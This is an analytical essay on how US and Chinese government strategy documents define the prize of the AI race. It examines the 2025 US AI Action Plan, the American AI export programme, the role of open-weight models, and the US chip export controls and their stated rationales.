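# How US and Chinese government strategy documents define the prize of the AI race

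## The possible prizes and what open models could do to each

The "AI race" usually means the competition between the United States and China to lead in artificial intelligence (AI). In a 2017 strategy, China's State Council, the country's top administrative body, set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2025 the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan. President Trump has claimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

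The AI race may have several possible prizes that government officials treat as one. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (July 2025) instead describes the race as having "no clear prize or finish line", and contrasts it with the races to build the bomb before Hitler and to put a man on the Moon, where anyone could tell when the goal had been reached. The possible prizes differ in whether two countries can both have them, and in what happens to them once anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best.

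### Four prizes

In a race between states, the prize is what a government gains by leading, beyond what it would gain by following. Electricity, for example, made almost every country richer, including those that had no part in inventing it, so the prize for developing it first was much smaller than the enormous gain from having it.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races between the United States and China. Four have a prize, and the fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid.

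The adoption prize is the economic gain from using AI widely across a country's firms, services and government. Both countries can win it, since a Chinese factory's gains from AI don't reduce an American hospital's. Putting a good model to use everywhere matters more for this prize than inventing the best one. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Chan (2026) says Chinese policymakers are pursuing this prize rather than general AI.

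The market prize is the gain from having other countries build on one's own "AI stack": the chips, data centres, models, applications and standards that an AI service needs. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, speaking as White House AI adviser: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." One country's gain in market share is another's loss, but the two could still split the market.

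The military prize is the advantage in war, intelligence and cyber operations that a country gains from having better AI or using AI better. Two countries cannot both hold the same advantage, though one might lead in cyber operations and the other in drones. Kahl and Mitre worry more about use than invention, citing slow American procurement and security agencies that lack early access to the newest models.

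The last possible prize is general AI, or AGI, which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. It is the only prize that might go to a single winner. AGI could do AI research, so it could help to build a successor that was better at the same work. Rendall and colleagues describe how this cycle might lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The first state to have superintelligence might find a rival's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, and so neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent. On this view, at most one party could win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects "a decisive economic and military advantage".

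Many people doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon pass any advance to the rival country. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, sees no "clear end point or a shiny medal for first place" and wants the United States to build power plants and factories and get companies to use the AI it already has. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what good it does to reach AGI first and then stand by while the rival catches up. The disagreement is mainly about whether a lead of some months would grow or disappear, and no past case settles it.

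### Open-weight models

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the code that runs it. Training sets the numbers. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify. Officials often loosely call open-weight models "open-source", but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers usually publish the weights and withhold other components. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the software foundation Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source asks for.

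Publication is also irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the developer cannot guarantee that users will install a later fix.

Once a model's weights are public, any company with enough chips can offer it as a service, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running the chips. If the free model is good enough for the job, the maker of a better closed one can charge only for the difference. Buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable and producers lose their margin, which economists call commoditization. Model capability becomes something like a common good, which one country can use without leaving less for the next, though somebody still has to pay for the compute, the processing power that runs the model.

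How far has this gone? Everything depends on how good the open models are, and the estimates vary:

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
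| Epoch AI, a research group | Average of the best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Best open model on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model evaluator, in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |

The rows cover different models on different tests, so they do not show a trend, but they put the lag between three and eight months. Raschka compares only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true gap is probably wider. In cyber operations, the gap is wider even among public models. In a joint British and American government test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, performed significantly below the most recent frontier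 models.

For ordinary commercial work, a lag of a few months may not matter much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest Chinese open models can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer who priced an hour of coding help at roughly $10 with a top American model and under 50 cents with DeepSeek. The same paper, though, places the pressure mainly on the model layer. Companies can still earn money from distribution, their own data and customer relationships, so commoditization may shift profit to another part of the stack without changing the total much.

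### A worked illustration

As a made-up example, suppose the leading country's best model scores 100 on a capability scale. The trailing country can build a model that scores 60. If it can also download open models, it can use one that scores 90.

The first kind of prize is proportional to the gap, as a military advantage might roughly be. This prize falls from 40 to 10, so the leader loses three quarters of it even though its own model is as good as before.

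Now suppose the prize goes to whoever first reaches 120, the point at which, say, general AI begins. Open models that trail the frontier don't change the prize or who reaches it first, but they can shorten the time the leader has it alone. If every score rises by ten points a month, the leader arrives after two months. The follower arrives after six months on its own or three with open models, so the leader's time alone falls from four months to one. Open models make no difference if one month is enough for the leader to pull away for good, but otherwise they remove most of the value of being first.

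For adoption, how capable a country's available models are matters more than the gap between leader and follower. If open models move the follower's firms from a 60 model to a 90 model, the leader's firms lose nothing, so the world's total gain rises while the extra gain from leading shrinks. The follower can even get more from AI than the leader if more of its firms use it. If half the follower's firms use the 90 model and three in ten of the leader's firms use the 100 model, multiplying the model's level by the share of firms using it gives 45 for the follower and 30 for the leader.

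These numbers don't measure the market prize. If a bank in Nairobi can get a 90 model for free, the remaining competition is over whose 90 model it picks and whose chips it runs the model on. The model and the chips can come from different countries. Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and Sacks has argued that Chinese AI systems running on American chips are better for the United States than pushing China to build its own. His 80 percent test does not determine which country wins when a Chinese model runs on American chips.

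A weakness of the illustration is that it assumes the follower gets open models from outside, when the strongest open models are currently Chinese. A Chinese ministry gains little from downloading Kimi that it could not have had from Moonshot directly. The jump from 60 to 90 therefore describes third countries better than China, although Chinese laboratories do learn from each other's publications. Z.ai, for example, has adopted an efficiency technique that DeepSeek developed.

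The economist Li Gan has worked out a formal version of the same point. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, AI laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and the odds of one laboratory against another are

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\kappa (T_2 - T_1)}$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the months in which they arrive at the goal and $\kappa$ measures how much arriving early counts. With $\kappa$ at zero the prize is a lottery. With a very large $\kappa$ the first to arrive takes everything. Gan sets it at 0.075, which makes a one-year head start worth odds of about 2.5 to 1; by the same formula a three-month head start is worth only 1.25 to 1. If every laboratory publishes its findings at once, nobody has a head start and the contest disappears. Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of that: they come late, laboratories keep some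 research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The value of $\kappa$ comes from fitting a scenario, not from data, and the players are companies, so the result carries over to governments only by analogy. Still, it isolates the quantity that matters. A government that believes in a high $\kappa$ can watch open models come within three months of the frontier and see no reason to slow down.

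### The documents and how much they bind

What each government believes has to come from what it has published, and the publications vary a great deal in force.

In the US, an executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies. They must follow it within existing law, but it cannot supply new money, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. An action plan is weaker. It lists what an administration intends and what it wants agencies to do, but it puts no legal duty on companies. Export rules do bind companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes them, can require a licence before a company sends listed chips or software abroad, and a company that ships without one faces penalties. An advisory commission's report is the weakest of these documents. In 2024 the U.S.-China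 Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Writers on the AI race often quote that line, but the commission advises Congress and cannot start such a programme.

The Chinese system is harder to rank. In a 2013 guide, Ahrens calls its policymaking "fragmented and opaque", though with a recognisable structure. The State Council oversees policy and presents it to the National People's Congress, the legislature, which approves the five-year plan for the whole economy. The State Council also sends plans for single fields, such as the 2017 AI plan, to lower levels of government, which write their own matching plans. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates and annotates Chinese documents, describes State Council notices as policy directives to all levels of government.

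"Opinions" are officially defined as a "presentation of views and proposed solutions regarding important issues", according to Carbon Brief's *China's leadership calls for strict control of fossil fuels*. They set a general direction for lower levels of government to turn into concrete policy, and their recommendations are by implication non-binding. They should still be taken seriously, because many Chinese government documents generally count as binding even though they fall outside the country's Legislation Law, according to Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*.

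Two further kinds of text come from the Communist Party. A Politburo readout is the official summary of a meeting of the party's top leaders, and CSIS treats the Politburo's study sessions as signals of what the leadership finds important. An essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, contains no orders, but ministers and national leaders write for the journal, and CSIS rates it "highly authoritative" on the party's official position.

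The documents with legal force give less of the reasoning behind policy than those without it. An export rule can stop a shipment while giving only a paragraph or two of reasons, whereas a party essay may explain the thinking at length.

### Why stated aims may not be the real ones

Officials write strategy documents for an audience, and talk of a race is persuasive. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the researcher Samm Sacks says of Washington, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The article argues a case, and the outlet's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, but some of the evidence is hard to dismiss. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded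 that this was a sales pitch. Departments seeking bigger budgets have a similar motive. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors warned of Chinese spending. The officials who wrote about a race may have believed in it, but the word "race" alone is weak evidence of what they hoped to win.

Neither government would publish its most sensitive military plans, so the military prize probably matters more to officials than the public documents indicate.

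The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and, as Transformer notes, suggests broad use across many sectors more than a machine that outthinks people. Translating it as "AGI" can make an industrial policy look like a bid for superintelligence. Chinese directives also vary in how clear they are meant to be. The *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (2025), which covers central directives from 1949 to 2023, builds on a scheme that sorts them into those that forbid, those that authorise and those that are ambiguous. Foreign readers should therefore be slow to read a precise goal into a directive that the central government left vague.

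Three questions make these very different documents comparable: what would count as winning, how would the government measure it, and what does the document contain about open-weight models? The second question helps test the answer to the first, because a goal with a number and a date is harder to write for show. Documents will often leave one of the three unanswered. Such an omission is weak evidence in a 2017 plan, written before open-weight models mattered much, and stronger evidence in a 2026 strategy.

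## The 2025 US AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Its one-sentence policy section sets the goal of preserving and extending America's "global AI dominance", so that people flourish, the economy stays competitive and the country is secure (Federal Register, 2025). The order uses a definition of AI from existing law but does not define dominance. It gave three White House officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving it.

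The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios (the president's science adviser), David Sacks, and Marco Rubio (the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser) signed it. Its three pillars contain thirty headings, each with recommended actions for federal agencies.

### The largest ecosystem

The AI Action Plan states the prize at the start of its introduction: the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The White House doesn't define "ecosystem", but a later passage names the parts when it calls for American chips, models and applications to become the "gold standard" worldwide, with allies building on them. The reasoning resembles the usual account of computer operating systems, in which developers write software for the system most people use, and that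 software makes the system more useful and attracts more users.

The Action Plan's introduction puts the market prize first and presents the economic and military gains as results of it. Foreign sales bring in revenue, but it is less obvious how they would strengthen the US armed forces. Two routes seem plausible: the revenue could pay for better AI, and countries that depend on American technology might be easier to recruit into American export controls. The introduction mentions neither, though the plan's third pillar relies on something like the second.

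The White House then compares AI to the space race. The comparison fits badly because the Moon landing settled that race for good, whereas a country with the largest AI ecosystem one year can lose that lead the next. The White House also wants "the United States and its allies" to win, which is inconsistent with a race for the most customers, since the allies are supposed to be the customers.

A country that came second in the AI race would still get many of the benefits that the Action Plan promises. These include most of the ones predicted in its introduction, such as new drugs and materials, new media, and the reading of ancient scrolls that nobody could read before.

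The plan has no number or date for victory, but officials offered some elsewhere. MeriTalk reported a more exact version of Sacks's 80 percent test, in which American technology should make up about 80 percent of global compute in five years. According to CIO Dive, he told an audience that if Huawei had 80 percent instead, "that means we lost." Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, similarly said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) that "the metric is market share." Axios pointed out that calculating the share is a major complication. For instance, counting chips sold could give a different winner from counting models in use.

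On compute, at least, the United States was already close to Sacks's target. Colin Kahl of Stanford University writes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies control roughly 70 percent of global AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent. Data centres that American companies do not control also use American chips, so the share that runs on American technology is probably higher still. Meeting Sacks's test therefore mostly means keeping a lead. In the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio likewise wanted the world to *continue* to run on American technology.

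### Sorting the aims by prize

The first pillar, on innovation, begins by stating that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them. The rest of the pillar gives far more space to the second aim. Three of its fifteen headings contain the word "adoption". By contrast, the section on advancing the science of AI recommends only one action, giving research on new paradigms priority in federal investment. The plan leaves the building of powerful models to private companies and treats the government's job largely as removing regulations.

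In the plan, the White House sees "the limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large, established organisations, as the bottleneck, and doubts that a shortage of models or tools is the main problem. It gives healthcare as an example of a sector held back by distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Its proposals include national standards for particular sectors and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI tools with a regulator's support and share the results. Federal agencies would also, as far as practicable, give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit.

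Faster adoption at home may not count as winning a race, since both countries can achieve it. The plan does not compare civilian adoption in the United States and China. It does call for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to regularly assess how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in their national security establishments. The plan seems to treat adoption as a contest in national security and simply as a benefit everywhere else.

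For the armed forces, the plan's stated aim is to keep America's "global military preeminence" through aggressive adoption of AI. Most of the actions are routine, such as identifying the skills the workforce lacks, listing the workflows that AI could automate, and setting up a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems. One action that could matter a great deal in a war is for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Pursuing the military prize would then leave less computing power for the adoption prize. The plan contains little about combat itself, which the Pentagon's own strategy covers.

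The second pillar covers data centres, chip factories and electricity, which are needed to win any of the prizes. The White House admits that electricity is a weakness, because American power capacity has barely grown since the 1970s while China's grid has expanded fast. But it considers the United States the world leader in data centre construction, chip performance and models.

Under the third pillar, American companies would export the full AI stack to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, because customers they turned away would buy from rivals. The United States would deny advanced chips to adversaries. The plan calls for location checks on chips, closer monitoring of where exported chips end up, and extending export controls to the components of chipmaking machines. Allies would have to apply similar controls. If an ally's companies sold adversaries what American companies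 could not, Washington could respond with secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology.

None of these aims has a numerical target. The plan does list ways of tracking some of them:

| Aim | Prize | How agencies would track it |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful AI systems | Any, including general AI | CAISI assessments of American and rival models |
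| Adoption by firms and civilian agencies | Adoption | Census Bureau survey of firms; studies of productivity in selected sectors |
| Adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies | Military | Regular comparison with competitors and adversaries |
| Data centres, chip factories and electricity | All | No overall measure |
| Exports of the full stack | Market | CAISI assessments of the adoption of foreign AI systems and of the state of competition |
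| Denial of chips to adversaries | Military, with some effect on the market | Location checks on chips; monitoring of end users |

The plan sets no threshold for winning, so a government could take every measurement in the right-hand column and still not know whether it had won.

### General AI is missing

The plan never uses the terms AGI, general intelligence or superintelligence. The nearest phrases are "the most powerful AI systems" and "general-purpose models", and the second comes from a passage about AI that proposes hypotheses and designs experiments in fields including biology, chemistry and materials science. The plan does not discuss AI that does AI research, which the argument for a single winner depends on. It proposes no federal project to build a model, and it does not address what the United States would do if it reached general AI first.

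Some of the plan's actions would suit a government that did expect general AI. Intelligence agencies would collect information on foreign frontier AI projects. New data centres for military and intelligence work would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states, partly because future AI might have "vastly expanded capabilities". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, but the reason given is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The plan does not discuss people losing control of AI.

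The omission is fairly good evidence about the plan's aims. A congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI only eight months earlier, so the idea was not obscure. Sacks also argued publicly against the single-winner view less than three weeks after signing the plan. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that five American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier. His evidence, quoted in Fortune (2025), was that the top models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and overtaking each other with each release. If that pattern held, being first would bring little advantage.

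The plan may instead omit general AI because officials did not expect it until the 2030s, after the period the plan covers. The White House describes the plan's goals as ones for "near-term execution", and RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* describes the plan's contents as short- and medium-term steps. Sacks added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". The text shows that general AI was not an aim of this plan, but not that nobody in the White House believed in it.

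### The passage on open models

The White House first gives three reasons for encouraging open models, all of which would hold even if the United States had no rival. Startups can adapt them without depending on the provider of a closed model. Many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to an outside company. Academics need access to weights, and often to training data, for rigorous experiments.

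The AI Action Plan says that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It therefore calls for America to have "leading open models founded on American values".

The 2025 US AI Action Plan bases the "geostrategic value" of open models on their potential to become standards, which is the market prize. It does not argue that open models would strengthen the armed forces, or address whether free models might reduce the lead of American companies that sell closed ones. Its claim is also weaker than the phrase "geostrategic value" suggests on its own, since it says only that open models "could" become standards in "some areas". A *leading* open model need only outperform other open models, so having one does not require anyone to publish the country's most powerful system.

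The Action Plan says the choice between open and closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer" and the government's part is to create a supportive environment. This rules out ordering developers to publish their models and fits poorly with banning them from doing so. The geostrategic value of open models therefore depends on companies that may have no commercial reason to release them. A company that relies on subscriptions to a closed model loses money by giving away a good substitute, though one that rents out computing power may gain because users need somewhere to run the free model.

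The plan then recommends five actions, which are weaker than the argument for them. The first would develop a financial market for compute. A startup that needs a lot of computing power must often sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud companies. With spot and forward markets, like those for commodities, it could buy smaller amounts when it needed them. The next two actions concern the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, models and data. The fourth is a new federal research plan. Only the fifth mentions open models. Under it, a Commerce Department agency would bring together interested parties to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use them. None of the five would have the government pay to train an open model or promote one abroad.

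### Dominance and free models

The plan opens with a quote from Trump demanding "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also encourages companies to give away models that anyone in the world can download, which may conflict with that goal.

Publishing good models undermines American dominance if dominance means having capabilities that no other country has. But if it means that most of the world uses American technology, giving some of that technology away is an ordinary business tactic. Google, for example, made Android's code free and got its software onto most of the world's phones. The Action Plan's claim about having the largest AI ecosystem fits this second meaning.

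On this reading, open models help the US win the market prize by reaching customers that closed models can't. A foreign government ministry with secret files may refuse to send them to any American company's servers, so it will need a model it can run itself. If all the good ones are Chinese, it will choose a Chinese one. If it chooses an American open model instead, its engineers will learn American tools, and it may later buy American chips or cloud services.

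China can download the weights of American open models, so a Chinese laboratory could study and build on them, and a military unit could adapt them. The White House promises in the third pillar to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment", but open models let adversaries benefit from both. The passage on open models does not mention this problem and sets no level of capability above which a developer should keep the weights private.

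The objection is weaker in practice than in principle, because Chinese laboratories already have better open models than the American ones they could download. The White House also expected rivals to catch up, writing that the risks in American frontier models were probably a preview of what adversaries would soon have. If so, publication would only help rivals catch up some months earlier. The objection would become much stronger if the plan succeeded and American open models led the world.

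Restricting chip exports could then help the US keep its lead. A model is of limited use to a country that lacks the compute to run it at scale, so free models and scarce chips would make a coherent policy. The plan does not set out this argument, and US practice has been inconsistent. Kahl notes that Trump agreed in December 2025 to sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

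A harder problem is that an open model does not tie its user to other American products. A government ministry can run an American model on Huawei chips without paying any American company. The United States would then have set a standard but earned very little from it. Exporting the model together with the chips, cloud service and applications would avoid this, and the administration tried roughly that next.

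### Order 14320 and the export programme

On the day the plan appeared, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export programme, according to the law firm Steptoe. The department announced the programme on the day of the deadline, 21 October 2025.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out the detailed rules the following spring. It gives the order's purpose as extending American leadership and making other countries less dependent on adversaries' AI. Companies form a consortium under an American lead member and offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from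 the United States. If the Commerce Department approves the package, American officials put it on a "menu" for foreign buyers. The consortium may also get diplomatic help, referrals for federal financing and faster review of export licences, but the department guarantees none of these.

The rules' provision on open-weight models is more concrete than anything in the plan. The owner of a closed model must be at least 51 percent American, but for an open-weight model it is enough that an American company deploys, adapts, secures and supports it. A French open model could therefore count as part of an American package if an American company provided those services. However, Commerce will not approve any consortium that includes an open-weight model from a developer located in or controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. This excludes Chinese models even if an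 American company has modified them and runs them on American chips.

The rules are also less strict about nationality than the programme's name suggests. In exceptional cases, they allow a foreign "national champion" to supply most of the hardware, or the model itself, in a package for its own country. The United States would then share a market that it might otherwise lose.

Commerce officials described the American AI Exports Program as central to the race. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt says that continued American leadership depends on exporting AI to allies. According to the department, he later said that the next generation of the world's AI infrastructure should rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

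The US AI export program received 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce official David Fogel said that this was three times what the department had expected, and added, "This is a race America has to win" (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff to do the work.

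Commerce approved the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then the programme had a new name, American SI Exports, after the government began calling AI "super intelligence". The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) uses the same label for the office that handles these exports. The products are still chips, cloud services and business software. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single foreign deal without offering the whole stack.

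It is too early to judge the programme by its sales, and it is unclear whether it will cause any. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that it could become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. They want the administration to treat it as economic statecraft. Salesforce, for example, is on the list, but according to Stan, the company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Its future foreign sales would therefore be weak evidence that the programme had worked.

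Under a partial safeguard in the call for proposals, an application is stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But Commerce uses no fixed scoring formula and can approve a package for any foreign market. Finding out whether the programme adds to American market share would require comparing the approved consortia with similar companies that sold abroad without its help.

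### One finish line or several

The best-known criticism of the plan is Kahl's article in Foreign Affairs, which accuses the administration of treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Kahl sees at least four contests: over the most advanced models, over computing infrastructure, over whose technology and standards the world uses, and over AI in physical things such as robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one does not guarantee leading in the others. Kahl thinks the most likely outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies lead in advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines.

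Kahl's reading of the introduction is mostly fair. The space-race comparison and the promise of a "roadmap to victory" suggest a single contest with one winner. But Kahl overstates the promised advantages, calling them "overwhelming" where the White House wrote "broad".

The criticism fits the rest of the plan less well. All four of Kahl's contests have headings there: powerful models in the first pillar, data centres and chips in the second, exports and standards in the third, and robots and drones under manufacturing. The plan never mentions that the two countries might each win some of them. It also proposes little on robots and drones, where Kahl thinks China could gain ground. The manufacturing heading has two actions, which are to invest in new technologies through existing programmes and to hold meetings about supply chains for robots and drones.

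*Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper from RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. National security circles imagine a sprint of a few years to AGI, whereas the paper predicts a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, and it proposes a national strategy for that. Its criticism is aimed at opinion in Washington rather than at the Action Plan, which doesn't describe a sprint to AGI. The two documents nearly agree on the main point, since the White House also thinks slow adoption is holding the country back.

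A supporter of a diffusion strategy could agree with the AI Action Plan that slow adoption is a problem and still find its measures too limited. The plan proposes pilots, standards, training and meetings, but it sets no target for the share of hospitals or small firms that should be using AI by a given year. It also does not rank adoption against its other aims for money or attention.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also for RAND, defines the prize differently, as the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. By this definition, a country that adopts AI quickly but handles failures badly could fall behind a slower one. The plan includes some of the safeguards this would require, including federal teams for responding to AI failures, a centre for sharing warnings about threats to infrastructure, and screening of orders for synthetic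 DNA. But it treats these as protection against particular dangers, and its measures of adoption would count a hospital's new AI system as progress even if the system's mistakes outweighed its benefits.

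## US reasons for controlling chip exports

The Commerce Department helps American companies sell AI abroad, but it also restricts which AI chips they can sell there. Its Bureau of Industry and Security has limited China's purchases of these chips since 2022. Officials first justified the restrictions by citing China's military. By January 2025 they also wanted to control where anyone could train a frontier model. Later that year the Trump administration began to argue that selling China some chips would serve the United States better than selling it none.

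### A lead with no upper limit

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for export controls. Until then, he said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

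Sullivan's reason was that many other technologies depend on these chips. He argued that advances in computing were leading to discoveries in almost every science, to economic growth and to more modern armed forces. A lead in chips would therefore help with any of the prizes, which he did not rank.

The two aims call for different policies. Under a sliding scale, each new generation of American chips frees an older one for sale to China. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to release the older one, and it can gain as much by slowing its competitor as by speeding itself up. Sullivan was fairly open about the value of slowing a competitor. He claimed that sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips in its military equipment, and concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for harming adversaries. He did not say how large a lead would be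 enough, so the United States could not say when it had succeeded.

BIS acted three weeks later, on 7 October. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), describes two rules that require a licence to send China advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, or equipment for making advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories. In *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), the law firm Covington saw the rules as the approach Sullivan had previewed.

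The reasons in the release are narrower than Sullivan's. BIS wrote that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make faster and more accurate military decisions. It also mentioned logistics, autonomous military systems and the surveillance of Chinese citizens, but not economic growth. A year later BIS tightened the rules and described AI models as a route to China's goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". The law firm Gibson Dunn quotes this passage in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

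But the rules cover chips above a certain performance whether the buyer is an army or a bank. One defence is that China's army can get whatever Chinese companies have. In a later Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan writes that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so civilian breakthroughs flow directly into national security. If so, even a purely military aim would require broad controls, but an official who wanted to hold back China's whole economy would write the same rules.

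### Keeping frontier training in trusted places

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) exempted some buyers and capped others, depending on where they were located and headquartered. The top group was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The bottom group was about two dozen places, most of them under an American arms embargo. China was the most important of these. Every other country fell in between, including Israel, Singapore and several NATO members.

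BIS measured the caps in "total processing performance", which multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) converts them into the advanced chips of the time:

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
| Companies from the 18 allies, buying for use there | None |
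| Small buyers in the middle group | About 1,700 chips a year each, outside the national cap |
| All other ordinary buyers in a middle-group country, together | 50,000 chips from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington |
| An approved data-centre company from the middle group | Up to 320,000 chips over two years |
| Companies from China and the rest of the bottom group | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

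The framework also limited where companies could put their chips. An American or allied company with the highest level of approval could build data centres in the middle group of countries without asking permission each time. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the top group and could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). An American company also had to keep at least half of its chips in the United States. The law firm Gibson Dunn could find no precedent for such a requirement in the export regulations.

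In the same release, Sullivan said the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries. In its fact sheet, the White House called this "keeping frontier training at home" and said it also wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails". It therefore pursued two prizes through the Framework. It wanted foreign hospitals and banks to use American technology, which is the market prize. It also wanted the ability to build the most advanced models to stay with a small group of governments, which is the closest American export rules have come to treating the frontier itself as the prize.

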